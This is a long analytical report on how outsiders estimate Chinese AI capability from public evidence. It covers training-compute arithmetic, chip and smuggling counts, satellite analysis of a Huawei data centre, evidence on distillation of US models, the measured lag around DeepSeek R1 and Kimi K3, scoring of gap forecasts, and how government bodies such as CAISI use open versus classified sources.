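Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. For a language model, a standard approximation is

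training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, gives 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

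6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI's figure is 3.4 × 10²⁴. The small difference may come from work that the formula leaves out. The formula uses the number of parameters active for each token, which for V3 is 37 billion out of 671 billion. Using the total instead would give an answer 18 times too high.

Analysts can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chip's rated speed and the share of that speed the developer achieved. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with few chips can compete, uses this method for RoseTTAFold, an academic model that predicts the shapes of proteins. RoseTTAFold's developers used 64 chips for four weeks, and the essay assumes they achieved 30 percent of the rated speed.

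For V3, DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by that time gives 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, about a third of the chip's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. (DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the rated speed is twice as high, so the true share was lower.) A third is a plausible rate for a large training run, so DeepSeek's figures for size, data and time are consistent with each other. They all come from DeepSeek, however, and false figures chosen to be consistent would also pass this check. Anyone can count the parameters in the downloaded weights, but the weights don't show how many tokens DeepSeek used in training.

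Epoch AI grades its confidence in each estimate.

| Model | Country | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | Open | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | Open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| GLM-4.5 | China | Open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
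| Qwen3-Max | China | Closed | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | US | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | US | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US | Closed | No estimate | Unknown |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | Closed | No estimate | Unknown |

Outsiders thus know more about the training compute of leading Chinese models than of leading American ones. The reason is openness rather than nationality, since the estimate for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is rated "Confident" and the one for Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max "Speculative". Any comparison between the countries is only as reliable as the less certain estimate. GPT-5 appears to have taken about 16 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2 Thinking, but the GPT-5 figure is little more than an informed guess.

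DeepSeek did not name the chips it used to train V4, and the formula can't identify them either, because it only counts operations.

### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek priced V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental rate of $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. DeepSeek said in its report that this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, the price of buying chips and the later training that turned V3 into R1.

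The $5.6 million covers one training run, but many readers mistook it for the cost of R1, or even of DeepSeek's whole effort. It isn't comparable to the billions that an American company spends in a year on its entire business. AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and Epoch AI finds that even MiniMax and Z.ai, which have far fewer chips than their American rivals, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

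A fairer comparison would price a rival's final run in the same way. Epoch AI very roughly guesses that training OpenAI's o1, the model R1 followed, took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At V3's cost per operation, that would be about $65 million. DeepSeek would still look about ten times as efficient, but some claims about R1's low cost implied a much larger gap.

Three US security agencies object to the figure for another reason. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls it misleading because it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek acquired by distillation. DeepSeek may have paid little for this data. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, even 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million. The larger omission is what American companies spent developing the models that produced the data,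 which no Chinese accounts would include.

### Counting chips from outside

A training run shows what a developer has already done with its chips. To judge what a country's developers could do next, analysts try to count all the chips those developers can use. They start with sales data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists its sources as earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports. Customs records then help show where the chips went. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 percent in the United States.

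Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI relies mainly on public indictments and journalism for its evidence. It estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, but given the uncertainty about smuggling alone, it could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.9 million.

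China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but the trade figures don't show how many chips were in the servers.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part study in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a higher total. One analyst added up chip shipments, domestic production, reported smuggling and estimated use of Western cloud services and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague then estimated how much computing China's AI workloads need and got 2.8 million. The second analyst already knew the first result and admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the close match is weaker support than it appears. The total includes rented Western computing, which Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out.

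Official use of compute figures doesn't necessarily make them more reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) charts China's AI computing using data from Epoch AI, so its chart doesn't independently confirm Epoch's figures. The Fed treats the data as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, find that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity vary even more, by a factor of 15. Their own count, for SemiAnalysis, covers more than 1,000 sites and totals over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 for the United States. By that count, China has more than two-fifths of America's capacity, but its share of AI computing power since 2022 is only about a seventh of America's. Both figures can be right, because many data centres do ordinary work such as storing files, and Chinese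 AI chips do less computing per watt.

#### Reading a data centre from above

Satellite pictures help estimate the computing capacity of individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* examines a campus in Inner Mongolia where Huawei runs its own AI chips. It estimates each building's electrical power from the visible cooling equipment, then uses what is known about the chips to convert that power into computing capacity.

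The analysts dated the start of operations from small signs in satellite images. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured streaks in the image. In March 2026 a crane still stood over Building 4 and no water vapour was visible above its cooling towers. By May some of its fans showed streaks and cars were parked in front, so the analysts counted it as running. By August the campus had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, up from 19,000 and 42 megawatts fourteen months earlier.

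Several inputs to the estimate can't be seen in satellite images. The analysts inferred the chip types and assumed that about 76 percent of the racks were in use, a figure reported for the surrounding district. If all the racks were in use, the total would be almost a third higher. The images also don't show whose models run there.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that the campus has roughly 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. That would give Colossus 2 about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than half of what Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for all of China at the end of 2025. Even a large error about Horinger's racks wouldn't close the gap between the two sites. But Horinger was never hidden (work began with an official ceremony), and a secret site would be harder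 to find.

#### Owners, users and future supply

A chip's owner often isn't its user. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power, while much of Google's serves outside customers and other parts of the company rather than its AI laboratory. Chinese developers also rent chips, sometimes in other countries, so even a perfect count of chips inside China would leave out some of what Moonshot or Z.ai can use.

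According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, partly because of a pause in Nvidia's official exports. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. With Chinese-made memory alone, that figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028.

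A change in US export policy could add more to China's computing power than years of Huawei's growth. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping export controls and estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Forecasts of Chinese AI therefore depend partly on decisions in Washington, which satellite images can't help predict.

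### The evidence on distillation

In the strict sense, distillation means training a model to match the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to each possible next token. Outsiders usually can't get those probabilities from a closed model, so they train on its written answers instead.

Some Chinese researchers have described distilling US models in their own papers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job adverts and government documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. These papers show that distillation takes place, but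 10,750 examples are far too few to explain how China's leading models were built.

American developers can see more because the requests pass through their servers. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax, according to Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in Interconnects. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's use of Claude was too small to matter much for V4 and was probably the work of a small team.

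The September advisory goes further. In it, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations" (intermediaries that hide where a request comes from) and premium subscriptions that whole teams of developers share. They conclude that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work.

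The agencies give little evidence that readers can check, and some of it is hard to reconcile with public release dates. They list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out later. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may be using "V3" to include updates such as V3.1 and V3.2, but most of the listed models still can't have contributed to the original V3, whose $5.6 million cost figure the agencies call misleading.

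The release dates also limit how much distillation could have helped Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5 was less than two months old when K3 came out, so its answers could have influenced only the last weeks of K3's training.

Outsiders without access to server records can look for signs of distillation in a model's writing. Analysts compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and some comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight this evidence deserves, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's. A model could pick up such habits without deliberate distillation, because the internet contains a lot of AI-written text.

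Chinese officials have mostly defended the technique instead of discussing particular cases. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that distillation was standard practice and that they were open to acting on real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. The same month, the commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that after the advisory the ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as neutral and common, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for new restrictions.

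Distillation is common and legal, but these companies may still have broken their suppliers' terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. For judging a program's strength, how much distillation helps matters more than whether the companies broke those terms.

### How much of the catch-up does it explain?

Sources disagree about why Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and both sides have an interest in their answer. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

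The amounts of data can't settle the argument. If each of MiniMax's exchanges held about 10,000 tokens, 10 million of them would yield 100 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion in V3's training data. But a small amount of good data can improve a model a lot late in training. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models.

DeepSeek used R1's answers to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Epoch AI gives the results. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9, compared with 79.8 for R1. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the larger version scored 62.1 percent and the smaller 33.8, compared with 71.5 for R1. Distillation can therefore transfer a lot of ability, but a small model gains much less of it, and some skills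 transfer better than others.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this and a few other cases that distillation can make a developer's computing several times more effective. The model Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one of the methods used. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other tasks.

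Developers who use distillation tend to describe it as a starting point. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written from inside the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mostly prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and that the main gains come when the model trains on problems whose answers a computer can check. Chinese companies could pay human experts to write the preparatory material, but copying a model is cheaper and faster. If that is right, blocking distillation would raise their costs and delay them but not stop them.

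The agencies' phrase "critical core" therefore seems too strong for the public evidence, though "one factor among several" may understate the case for a company such as MiniMax. Secret evidence could support a stronger claim, but the advisory doesn't include any.

### What a follower can copy

Epoch AI's essay considers distillation alongside other ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power might keep up. Such a developer could invent better methods, as DeepSeek has done several times. But testing methods takes a lot of computing power too, and the richest companies can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for price differences.

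A follower can also reproduce the leader's methods. Once others know that something is possible, they often do it quickly too. Within seven months, academics came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, with only a rough idea of how it worked. But a follower still needs time to find out which ideas work and perhaps three months to train a model with them, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. The leader can also copy the follower, most easily when the follower publishes its weights and methods.

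Only distillation clearly helps the follower more than the leader. If it lets a follower get three to five times as much out of its compute, a tenfold compute disadvantage shrinks to a twofold or threefold one. Epoch AI concludes that developers with few chips probably can't fully close the gap, though it admits that the evidence is thin and that a breakthrough could change this conclusion. It doesn't expect the US–China gap to narrow much in the next two or three years.

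This fits the fairly stable lag, but other explanations would fit it too. Epoch AI can estimate total computing budgets for some developers, but for too few developers and years to test whether the gap in ability follows the gap in computing.

### From chips to pace

The delays reported in late 2026 offer a partial test of a program's own strength. Moonshot forecast in The Business Times that its six-month release interval would at least double without overseas computing power. If each model needs a fixed amount of computing and nothing else takes time, a doubled interval means that Moonshot would lose half of its supply. If part of the six months goes to work that doesn't depend on chips, such as planning, the implied loss is larger. The forecast suggests that Moonshot gets at least half of its computing abroad, which a count of chips in China would not include.

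If each major Moonshot release gains six ECI points, two releases a year would leave the company two points further behind an American frontier that gains 14 points a year. One release a year would leave it eight points further behind, or about seven months of frontier progress. This is a pessimistic case, because Moonshot might use the longer wait to improve its methods and make bigger gains with each release. The new American rule also requires licences rather than banning access outright, and people close to a company may overstate how much a rule will hurt it.

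A program with a fixed supply of chips would fall further behind each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the leader's total grew at that rate while a follower's stayed the same, a tenfold gap would become a 25-fold gap within a year. Distillation that made the follower's computing power go three to five times further would then close much less of the gap.

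Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, has more than one possible cause. One person familiar with the matter blamed it partly on American companies' increasingly effective defences against distillation, and said that new limits on computing could delay the launch further. Z.ai was still training the model a week after those limits took effect on November 19, so they probably didn't cause the first part of the delay, unless overseas data centres had cut the company off in advance. Now that both restrictions are in force, an analyst who sees Chinese releases slow down will find it hard to tell which one is responsible.

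## Did the public record give warning of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3?

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Both models surprised Washington and shook the stock markets, although both companies had long been publishing papers and models. The two releases are a good test of open evidence because anyone can check what was public the day before each one.

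People may be surprised because nobody had the evidence (a failure of collection), because those who had it misjudged it (a failure of analysis), or because investors and officials weren't listening to the specialists who judged it correctly (a failure of attention).

### What was public before R1

| Date | Event | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V2 and a paper on it | New methods for training and running large models on fewer chips |
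| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek opens a preview of a reasoning model, R1-Lite | DeepSeek could copy the main idea of OpenAI's o1-preview within about ten weeks |
| November 28, 2024 | Alibaba releases a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview | A second Chinese company could do the same |
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3, with its weights and a technical report | A strong base model, with its size, training time and cost |
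| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | The reasoning method applied to V3 |

The public evidence was easy to collect. The papers were in English, the weights of V2 and V3 were free to download, and anyone could try the November preview on DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek said the preview matched o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems and promised to publish the weights later. According to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), Alibaba's preview scored 65 percent on the science questions of GPQA, two points below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

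Some people noticed DeepSeek's progress before R1. In November 2024, the newsletter ChinaTalk called the company a quiet giant leading China's AI race in the headline of a translated interview with its founder. When V3 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it a frontier-grade model and marvelled at its small budget. Neither predicted R1, but by the end of December its two main ingredients were public, and combining them was the obvious next step. Many other specialists had misjudged DeepSeek. Buck recalled that V3 surprised even employees of American AI companies, so there was some failure of analysis too.

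The stock market provides the best evidence that people overlooked public information. DeepSeek published V3's training cost in its December report, but the figure alarmed investors only about a month later, in the week after R1's release. Nvidia then lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in US history.

In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the panic over R1 to how and when DeepSeek released it. R1 launched with a free, well-designed app that showed users the model's reasoning, which American companies hid at the time. It also came out just before a run of American releases, and within two weeks it was clear that American companies were still ahead. Nobody could have predicted the effects of the app and the timing from the V3 report, so even an analyst who had forecast R1's abilities perfectly might have missed the panic.

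The warning signs are also easier to pick out afterwards. China's internet regulator had 302 generative AI services on its register in January 2025, and DeepSeek was not one of the four start-ups that commentators called China's "new AI tigers". (Moonshot was.)

In 2024, estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models depended heavily on the measure used. Recorded Future used Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on users' votes, and found that the gap had ranged from three to six months since January 2024. It briefly fell below three months in May, when a model from the Chinese company 01.AI caught up with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. On Epoch AI's index, which is based on benchmarks, a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 that same month, 14 months after GPT-4's release. R1 would have looked like another brief narrowing of an already short gap to someone following the votes, but like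 a sudden advance to someone following benchmarks.

Even R1's lag is uncertain. Recorded Future puts it at under three months because R1's rating was similar to that of o1, which Recorded Future dates to September 2024. But R1 was released in January, more than four months later. Measured from the full version of o1, released on December 17, the lag is 34 days. Mowshowitz thinks DeepSeek was roughly eight months behind overall and had caught up faster only in some respects.

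### What was public before Kimi K3

| Date | Event | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Moonshot publishes its Kimi Linear paper | The attention design that K3 would later use |
| November 2025 | CAISI tests Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot had the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release |
| January 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2.5 | A Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 |
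| May 2026 | Moonshot raises $2 billion | Investors valued the company at more than $20 billion |
| May 29, 2026 | Epoch AI publishes a new estimate of the open-weight lag | Open models had trailed by an average of four months since January |

A careful reader could have expected a strong model from Moonshot. CAISI had also said that K2 Thinking's release signalled growing depth in China's AI sector, with more companies reaching the domestic frontier. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that American companies were already building on Kimi models. The coding company Cursor had used one to help make its coding agent. But none of this revealed K3's release date or its size, which was 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4.

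The four-month estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) came out seven weeks before K3. It got much less attention in Washington than CAISI's eight-month estimate, perhaps because it was about open models rather than China, though by then the two comparisons were nearly the same. UK AISI also found that the lag in cyber tasks had shrunk, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI as already planning to test K3, so its analysis probably came out too late to warn anyone.

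In February, AI Proem gave a more direct warning in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*. Drawing on conversations in Beijing, it argued that Chinese companies could close the visible gap faster than most people expected. By its account, an American company might pay about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled training data and get one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese companies could then buy part of the data for $1 million to $2 million and use it to improve a base model, often one that DeepSeek had released openly. Their lag of some months would then be due more to waiting for data than to a lack of skill.

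The newsletter called these claims anecdotal, but they led to predictions that can be checked against K3. Catch-up should be fastest in skills that respond to such data, like tool use, and slower where pretraining matters most. K3's results fit that fairly well, since it was strong in coding and agentic work and weak on hard mathematics. The newsletter also expected big jumps in Chinese base models to cluster around DeepSeek's releases. K3 was a counterexample, because Moonshot built a much larger model than DeepSeek had.

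A week before K3's release, however, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, later said that a talented small team and strong research had made up for much of Moonshot's shortage of computing power, and that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. Whether K3 disproved the earlier statement depends on what "truly reach" means.

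### How markets and officials reacted

Investors took about a week to react to R1 and one day to react to K3. Towfighi and Isidore reported for CNN that on July 17 the Nasdaq fell 1.4 percent, Japan's market 4 percent and Taiwan's more than 6 percent. K3 can't account for all of those losses. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes it as adding to an existing selloff in technology stocks.

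David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called K3 "concerning" and used it to argue against regulating American companies, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had broken export controls by using Nvidia chips. As of late July, neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly responded, according to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). But Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said in Chow (2026), *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

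### Did K3 refute the estimates?

Axios wrote that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and gave CAISI's estimate of eight months as an example. K3's release could not disprove that estimate, which was for a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI put GLM-5.2, released a month before K3, only about six months behind. It was a mistake to treat one model's lag as a fixed measure of how far behind China was.

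The broader range is harder to defend, but K3 didn't refute it either. Fedasiuk wrote that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Few who looked beyond the leaderboards estimated so small a gap. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, suggested three to five months. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI and so has an interest in the answer, found K3 as good at agentic coding as the best public models of early 2026, which implies a lag of about three and a half to six and a half months. Mowshowitz's best guess was six months, and he cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of about eight months for the quality of K3's pretraining.

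Most of these figures lie near the bottom of the six-to-twelve-month range or just below it. They also fit Epoch AI's record, in which the gap had varied between four and 14 months since 2023. K3 was probably closer to the frontier than policymakers expected, perhaps by two or three months, but the uncertainty in its scores is about that large.

Mowshowitz adds that K3's preliminary ECI fell exactly on the Chinese trend line. That would mean K3 was predictable, though the match is weaker evidence if the line was fitted to data that included K3. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, also said K3 was roughly where he would have expected. But it is easy to be unsurprised in hindsight, and neither of them had published a predicted score for K3.

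K3 seemed to match American models partly because of what American companies had not released. scaling01 argued that nobody would be talking about catch-up if Anthropic and OpenAI had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, which had presumably finished training. Later rankings are consistent with that argument. K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The fall doesn't prove that the companies had been withholding models in July, because models they finished in August would have lowered K3's rank in the same way.

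When leading labs withhold models, a follower can look level with them on a leaderboard. But later releases can't change the date when an American model first reached K3's level, so the gap measured back to that date stays the same. This is one reason the estimates in months held up better than the headlines.

### Errors in both directions

Early estimates of the American lead were far too long. Chow recalls that some experts put it at three years or more when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) mentions a lead of up to five. China then passed GPT-4 in 14 months.

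Yet 14 months was much longer than many people expected at the time. In 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans were overrating Chinese language models and shouldn't let fear of China stop them from regulating AI. The slow catch-up with GPT-4 supports their view of the models of that period. It is weak evidence about later models, since Chinese developers matched the first reasoning models much faster.

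R1 then led many observers to overrate China again. According to Mowshowitz, they reasoned that because China had been far behind and was now close, it would soon be ahead. OpenAI released o3 three months later, and no Chinese model beat it for more than nine months.

Observers often overrate China right after a Chinese release, when they mistake the sudden drop in the measured gap for a trend, and underrate it when there hasn't been a release for a while. Mowshowitz lists ten occasions between R1 and K3 that could have set off another panic, nine of them Chinese releases. An analyst who raised the alarm each time would have warned of K3 only after many false alarms.

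Recorded Future compares fear of Chinese AI to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American leaders had poor data on Soviet missiles until satellite pictures settled the matter in 1961. President Lyndon Johnson later said, "We were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor." Satellite pictures can't show the gap between two AI programs, so they can't settle arguments about its size.

### Scoring a gap that nobody can observe

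On May 8, 2025, Recorded Future judged that Chinese models were three to six months behind and that the lag was shortening. It expected the gap to keep fluctuating within that range in the short term. Epoch AI's method gives a gap of a little over four and a half months for that day, so Recorded Future's estimate of the gap at the time was good.

The forecast did less well. On Epoch AI's December 2025 scores, the gap passed six months in mid-October and reached seven and a half months on December 1. On its refitted scores of September 2026, the gap on December 1 was 5.7 months, which is within the forecast range. The claim that the gap was narrowing also looks doubtful, because most estimates of the gap for K3 were about the same as in May 2025, 14 months earlier.

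Forecasters have a standard rule for scoring a range:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × miss

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range, α is the chance the forecaster gave of the answer falling outside it, and the miss is how far outside it fell. Lower scores are better. The rule penalises a range for being wide, and much more for being wrong. Recorded Future gave no exact probability, but suppose it was 80 percent sure, so that α is 0.2 and each month of error adds ten points. A less careful forecaster might have offered the whole four-to-14-month range with the same confidence.

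| Range | Score if the gap was 7.5 months | Score if the gap was 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | 18 | 3 |
| 4 to 14 months | 10 | 10 |

The lazy forecast wins on the first set of Epoch AI's scores and loses badly on the second, although the models did not change. A gap forecast can therefore be scored only if the forecaster names the index and its version in advance.

Forecasts of observable things are easier to score. For example, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's estimated ECI of 161 on December 23, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from November 7 to February 22. Anyone can check this once Epoch AI has scored Moonshot's next models. But the interval treats 161 as exact, while scaling01's own range for Mythos Preview is 158 to 166. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, a target of 158 would make the date more than two and a half months earlier,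 and a target of 166 would make it more than four months later.

Backward-looking estimates can also be tested if we assume that the gap stays constant. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap then implies that China would match GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, around the end of the year. Artificial Analysis (2026) judged K3 comparable to GPT-5.5 in July, about five months earlier than that. But K3 scored 155.5 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 scored about 158, so by that measure K3 hadn't caught up and the estimate had not yet failed.

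## How do governments use open evidence, and what do secret sources add?

CAISI, which produced the eight-month estimate, does unclassified work. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised it in June 2025, he asked it to carry out "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities and to lead the testing of American and adversary systems, according to a hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026). The intelligence agencies, which can use spies and intercepted messages, are responsible for finding out what foreign developers do not disclose. Since 2025 the White House has asked CAISI and the agencies to work together.

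### The official assignments

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* asked CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. It also asked CAISI to assess, with national security agencies, what American and adversary systems can do, how widely Americans use foreign AI, and the state of international competition. The intelligence agencies were to join CAISI, the Energy Department and White House staff in gathering and sharing intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects". The plan told the Pentagon and ODNI to compare how far American and rival security services had adopted AI, and it told the Commerce Department to work with intelligence officials to identify countries where smugglers divert restricted chips.

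In June 2026 President Trump made foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) assigns the work to the director of national intelligence. The collection covers chips, data centres, models, applications and government policies, which is far more than CAISI tests. Outsiders can't easily judge its effect, because the memorandum sets no deadline for this task, though it sets deadlines of 90 or 120 days for many others, and because an annex to it will be classified.

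On October 4 Trump put the same director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), the other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Although an intelligence director leads the group, its announced work is mostly domestic. In a post quoted in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026), Trump asked it to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead and to deal with consumers, religious organisations and companies, among others. Two weeks later, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the group was concentrating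 on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

CAISI's closest public cooperation with a foreign government is its joint work with UK AISI on Kimi K3. The two institutes published their results on July 23, 2026, a week after K3's release and four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI had downloaded the weights instead of using Z.ai's own service. A tester who has to use a rival's servers has less control over the experiment and may reveal private test questions.

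Governments don't publish everything they learn from public models. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were six to ten months behind in cyber tasks, based on its evaluations of models released between January and September 2025. It kept those evaluations internal and didn't publish its first analysis of the gap until July 2026. British officials therefore had the results before the public did, although anyone could have run similar tests.

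### A CAISI assessment as an intelligence product

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers the model's overall capability, cyber capability, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards. For each subject, a table gives CAISI's judgment, its test results, and the claims of the developer, Z.ai. Under overall capability, for example, the report quotes Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2's coding ability and compares them with the result of CAISI's private test. The table also notes where Z.ai had published no results. Readers can therefore tell which statements come from the developer and which CAISI checked.

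Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the director of national intelligence issued in 2015, requires US intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from judgment and consider alternative explanations. It also assigns a range of probabilities to each expression of likelihood.

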